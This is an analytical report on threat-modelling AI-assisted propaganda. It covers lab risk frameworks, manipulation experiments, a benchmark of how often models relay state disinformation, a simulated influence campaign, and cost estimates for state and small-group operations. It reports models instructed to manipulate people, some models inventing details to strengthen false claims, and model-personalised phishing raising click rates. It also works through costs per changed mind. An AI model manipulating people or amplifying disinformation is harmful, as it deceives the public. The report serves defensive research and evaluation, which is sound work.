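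| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | One of four systemic risks | Optional, as studies of human uplift are one of several methods it suggests |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | No threshold, because Anthropic thought the capability too poorly understood | None for persuasion |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | A review of evidence for governments | Not applicable, as it sets no tests for companies |

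OpenAI gave two main reasons for dropping persuasion. The risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, and many of the remedies, such as standards for labelling AI content, require action by society as a whole. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. In the 2026 document, it adds that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. The evidence on campaigns partly supports this, since a test before release can measure how persuasive a model is but not how many people an operator will reach with it.

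Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the company's reasoning. He agreed that society has to respond to persuasion but thought OpenAI still had its own part to play. He noted that the framework's first version had a "Critical" level for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. No model has come near that level in any experiment described here, but a company that stops testing for it would be slow to notice a model that reached it.

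Persuasion may pass OpenAI's test of newness. The company counts an outcome as new if the same actor could not have achieved it before at that scale or cost, and the lone operator in Bangladesh who produced 300 false stories probably meets that standard. Persuasion fails mainly on severity, where the definition is geared towards sudden disasters. The vaccine-sceptical headlines on Facebook may have put about 3 million Americans off vaccination. That probably caused far more than a few deaths, but over many months and with no single incident. The newer framework has a lower threshold, with an example of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but that too refers to a single incident. If AI made slow harms of this kind more common, neither definition would capture them well.

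#### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions in high-stakes settings, causing severe additional harm. It therefore covers conversations with a model but mostly excludes the articles, forged letters and fake audio that make up most known operations. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

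The test behind the threshold includes a low-tech baseline, which most persuasion tests lack. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side, so the cards served as the baseline, roughly equivalent to a campaign leaflet. Afterwards participants could commit to acting on their view, including with money.

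The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition, and in the other gave it a hidden aim but told it not to deceive. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, and the results varied between countries and subjects. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model had least success on health. The number of manipulative tactics the model used did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind, so counting them is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

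Cards are a weaker baseline than a trained canvasser, and the participants had signed up for a study. The test therefore measures part of the persuasion effect, and reach has to be estimated separately.

### A well-funded state agency

Suppose a state agency wants to weaken support for Ukraine in a European country. Money is not its main problem, since Quelle and colleagues cite leaked documents that put the annual budget of Russia's digital influence system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The table follows the six stages from making an item to lasting change.

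| Stage | Baseline without AI | Likely uplift | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making items | Salaried writers, copied articles | 2.4 times as many articles at DC Weekly, nearly four times as many fakes in Operation Overload | Almost none |
| Distributing them | State media, hired locals, fake likes at about a quarter of a cent each | More languages, less repeated text | Removals, which took 73% of sampled Overload posts on X in one quarter |
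| Reaching real people | Six covert networks got no likes on 84% of their tweets | Unmeasured | Readers' attention, editors' judgement |
| Being believed | Copied partisan articles that already persuade | Almost none for articles, several points in conversation | An unknown source, and few people willing to chat |
| Changing a vote or act | About zero in general elections | Unmeasured | Party loyalty |
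| Lasting | Roughly a third to a half of the effect after a month or so | Cheaper repeat contact (assumed) | Getting the same people to come back |

For a rough total, take the invented operation from the first section, which changes 1,000 minds without AI. Let its output rise 2.4-fold, as DC Weekly's did, with no change in persuasion per view. Assume that each extra item finds a quarter as many new viewers as an original one, which raises total views by 35 per cent. Assume also that writing took a tenth of the budget, and that the agency moves the money to distribution and gets a ninth more views. Then

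**1,000 × 1.35 × 1.11 ≈ 1,500 minds changed**

The total would be about 1,100 if the extra items reached no new viewers and about 2,700 if they reached as many as the originals did. The range comes entirely from uncertainty about the extra items' reach, which none of the before-and-after studies measured, so a better estimate of writing quality would hardly narrow it.

The agency can also use methods not included in this calculation, such as planting stories in real news outlets, as Dark Clark's operators did. These methods have achieved the widest known spread, and AI seems to add least to them because readers' trust comes from the outlets.

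### A small group without staff or language skills

Now take three people who speak only their own language, have $1,000 to spend and want to influence a referendum abroad.

| Stage | Baseline without AI | Likely uplift | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making items | Machine translation, old footage with false captions | Hundreds of fluent items, as in Bangladesh | Models' weaker command of some languages |
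| Distributing them | Bought accounts and advertisements, with 206,234 views for €130 in one test | Many personas that one person can run | Money, and account removals |
| Reaching real people | Very few followers | Unmeasured, and Anthropic saw no audience in Bangladesh beyond the operator's own channels | No trusted outlet |
| Being believed | Language errors that expose a foreigner | Possibly large (assumed), since GPT-3's unedited articles shifted agreement by 19 points against 23 for the originals | An unknown source |
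| Changing a vote or act | Recorded calls about voting rules | An imitation of a famous voice for $1 | Quick denials by officials and the press |
| Lasting | No staff to repeat contact | Conversations in a language the group can't speak | Few people reply |

AI should help this group most in conversation, and there are enough measurements to estimate the gain. In Chen and colleagues' advertising test, getting one person to start chatting cost $3.63 and the chat itself cost about 5 cents, so the $1,000 buys about 270 conversations. If each raises support by 13 percentage points, as in their survey, the group changes about 35 minds, and about 14 of those changes remain after five weeks.

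Without AI, the group could hire a speaker of the language. At an assumed $15 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs $3.50, plus the same $3.63 for advertising, so the money buys about 140 conversations. Ordinary people were a little over a third as persuasive as AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, so those conversations would change about 7 minds.

The uplift is roughly fivefold, from 7 to 35, but the result is still tiny. The price of a conversation falls only by half, because the model doesn't reduce the cost of finding people who will talk. The estimate generously assumes that strangers respond to the chatbot as paid participants did. However, the estimate would be too low if fake personas could start conversations in existing groups for almost nothing, and nobody has published a reply rate for that.

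Other attacks need no audience. The group might try to steal a campaign's emails and publish the embarrassing ones. In the phishing study by Czybik and colleagues, 3.9 per cent of people clicked on generic emails and 10.0 per cent on emails personalised by a model. For an office of ten people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is

**1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰ ≈ 33%, rising to 1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%**

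Not everyone who clicks a phishing link gives up a password, and campaign staff may be more careful than university employees. But this uplift is much more worrying than persuading 28 extra people in a referendum, because genuine stolen emails can interest newspapers that would ignore a fake account. A threat model that covers only persuasion would miss this risk.

A modeller also has to multiply the effect per group by the number of groups. One newcomer changes very little but a thousand would matter, so counting active small operators deserves as much effort as measuring any one operator's skill. Takedown reports can't supply that count because companies publish only selected cases.

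### When capability or use stands in for harm

Warnings about AI propaganda often rest on what a model can do or on a report that somebody used it. Both are evidence about the production stage. To estimate harm from either, the threat modeller has to assign values to all the later stages, and people who skip this step implicitly assume that every item finds a reader who believes it.

InfoOps Bench, by Quelle and colleagues, is a good measure of the production stage, but it has this limit. Their system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. Each week the researchers take 50 new claims and ask each of 17 models, in four ways, to write a post about each claim. One prompt is a plain request for a post, and another tells the model to play a news influencer or campaigner.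 A further model grades whether the answer weakens, keeps or strengthens the claim. The grader agreed with human judges in 92.3 per cent of cases.

The results also show whether models strengthen a claim when they relay it. Mistral's three small Ministral models strengthened the claim in 62 to 67 per cent of their answers, sometimes by inventing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol relayed the claim in 44.5 per cent of its answers and never strengthened it. A small group therefore gets better or worse propaganda than it asked for, depending on the model.

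The compliance rate can serve as *p*, the share of AI posts good enough to use, in the cost comparison by Goldstein and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 relays a claim 9 per cent of the time, so an operator needs about 11 attempts for each usable post if attempts are independent. An operator using Ministral, which complies 91 per cent of the time, needs barely more than one. Operators can choose among models, so the most compliant model that writes well enough determines the cost of propaganda in general. The average across all 17 models is a poor guide to that cost, and one company's strictness protects mainly against misuse of its own service.

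A low score has several possible causes. Haiku relayed only 70 per cent of 50 harmless political statements, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, so some of its resistance is general caution about politics. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash relayed 96 per cent of those statements but only 18 per cent of accurate claims critical of China. All the prompts were in English. Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages, where a group without language skills most needs help.

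The benchmark has no human writers or copied posts for comparison, and its researchers state that it measures whether models can serve a campaign, not whether the campaign changes beliefs. It is valuable as an estimate of *p*, but a headline about models "spreading propaganda" 91 per cent of the time would misuse it.

### Simulated campaigns

A simulation can include the later stages, but its designers have to decide how those stages work. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network of 10,000 AI "civilians" and 1,000 AI operators, with a manager that directs the operators in private. The campaign has ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. A post affects a civilian only if it appears in that civilian's feed and another model classifies it as relevant to the opinion in question.

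Each such exposure then moves the civilian's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10, by

**Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ**

Here *p* is the judged persuasiveness of the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, and *r* is a factor that shrinks when the same post appears again. *λ* is the rate at which this opinion can move, *d* is the direction of the post, and *γ* is the judge's confidence.

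The researchers ran the network 13 times with the operators and 13 times without, and compared the change in opinion. The campaigns raised support for eating insects by 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, but their size means little outside the simulation because the researchers chose the value of *λ*, which multiplies everything else. Doubling *λ* would roughly double each shift.

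The exposure is also unlike that of any campaign that researchers have measured. Operators made up one in eleven accounts, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator. In the 2016 Twitter study, the median user's feed contained no posts from the Internet Research Agency. Olejnik and colleagues, including Daniel Thilo Schroeder, who has warned about AI swarms elsewhere, say they are not estimating persuasion in the real world.

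Their comparison runs contain no campaign of any kind, so they can't show uplift even within the simulation. Researchers could easily fix this by adding a run in which the operators paste identical text, post only as often as a human employee could, and know nothing about the people they reply to. The gap between that run and the AI run would be the simulated uplift. Rerunning both with different values for trust and repetition would show which assumptions the gap depends on, which is what simulations do best. If AI's advantage disappeared whenever the simulated civilians distrusted new accounts, for example, researchers would know to measure that trust in real people first.

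### Why past failures are not a ceiling

AI propaganda could matter even though earlier propaganda mostly didn't. The low measured impact describes particular actors using particular tools, and the tools have changed quickly. In the 2023 phishing trial, emails written using expert rules drew far more clicks than GPT-4's. A year later, in a different trial, a fully automated system matched the experts, so a threat model that treated the 2023 gap as permanent would have been wrong within a year or so.

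AI has advanced further in conversation. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o's voice was about two-thirds as persuasive as a person, while by 2026 text models were beating champion debaters. These results don't give a rate of progress because one is for speech and the other for text, but it is clear enough that AI is becoming more persuasive.

Threat models should raise their estimates for more capable AI only at stages where capability was the limit. An AI model that argues twice as well doubles the effect on the people it talks to but does not reduce the cost of reaching them. Agents that build a following over months and chatbots that repeat planted claims could change the reach stage, but no one has measured how many people either one reaches. Threat models should include both with wide ranges rather than set them to zero for lack of evidence.

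Most of the evidence that generative AI has had little impact comes from national votes in rich democracies, so a modeller considering a conflict zone or a local referendum needs a separate estimate and should expect it to be less certain.

### Rare, large events

The calculations so far concern averages, which can stay low while the chance of one very damaging operation grows. None of OpenAI's 30 exposed operations reached Category Six on the Breakout Scale, the level for a policy response or a call for violence. If those 30 were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, because at a rate of 9.5 per cent, all 30 would miss Category Six one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater than this range.

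Producing more fakes also raises the chance of a rare, serious breakout, even if their quality stays the same. If each fake has a 1 per cent chance of one, whatever its quality, ten fakes have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one, and forty have about a 33 per cent chance. Operation Overload increased its output roughly fourfold. An argument from limited attention may hold for the average reader without ruling out this risk, since a single item that reaches the right editor or minister does not need a large share of anyone's attention.

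The 1 per cent is an assumption, and it would probably fall as fakes multiplied, because journalists learn to recognise a campaign and ignore it. Fakes from the same source are also not independent attempts.

In these cases, the timing of a fake and the reaction to it matter more than its persuasiveness. The Slovak audio clip appeared when the press could not easily answer it, and the largest consequence in Romania was a court's decision to annul the vote. A threat model for rare events should therefore describe situations, such as a legally required silence before a vote, a military crisis or a riot in progress, and what a convincing fake would lead officials and crowds to do within a few hours. It should also assess whether a voice actor, an old video or a forged letter would have worked in each situation, and how long it would have taken to arrange. AI's advantage in a crisis may be that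 it saves hours, which the average cost of an item doesn't capture.

A modeller should report this estimate and the average separately, because a single expected value would hide whether the concern is many small shifts in opinion or one severe incident.

### What evaluations should add

Pre-release tests of a model's persuasiveness should include a low-tech comparison. In tests of conversation, the comparison should be competent people who are allowed to paste prepared text, as staff in a real operation would. In tests of video, researchers should also present the same false claim as miscaptioned footage and as plain text, then ask participants what they believe afterwards and again some weeks later.

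Such comparisons need large samples, because two methods that both work differ less from each other than either does from nothing. A common rule gives the number of people per group as

**n ≈ 16 / d²**

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and the study has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A difference of 0.3 takes about 180 people per group, close to the size of the von der Leyen experiment, and a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600. Many existing studies were too small to find a modest advantage for AI, or to rule one out.

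AI companies and platforms could measure reach by reporting jointly on an operation. AI companies have the prompts and platforms have the readership data, so together they could state how many real accounts saw each item before and after the operators began to use a model. Two or three such reports would improve the state-agency estimate more than another survey of article quality would.

Modellers should also decide in advance what would change their minds. The thresholds in the next table are judgements, chosen so that crossing one would change the conclusions of the two worked examples.

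| Indicator | Latest measurement | What should raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who engage with a chatbot they see advertised | 0.88% | About 4%, where it matches the invented half-point post |
| Cost of starting a conversation | $3.63 by advertisement | Fake personas that get real replies for a few cents |
| Real reactions to covert accounts on X | One for every 3 to 50 posts | A sustained rise without more bought engagement |
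| Operators who reach Category Four or above | Experienced teams or existing outlets | A newcomer with no staff or outlet |
| Belief after a deepfake against belief after a cheapfake | No clear difference with 2023 tools | A gap of 0.1 standard deviations or more with current video models |
| Covert persuasion by an assistant people already use | 0.034 standard deviations, possibly zero | A clear effect without users noticing |
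| Chatbot answers that support a planted claim | 5% in one 2025 test | A higher rate on questions that many people really ask |

Modellers who use a baseline should be ready to lower their uplift estimates as well as raise them. If current deepfakes do no better than false captions in a large experiment, or platforms keep removing most of an operation's posts as its output grows, the estimate for those stages should come down.
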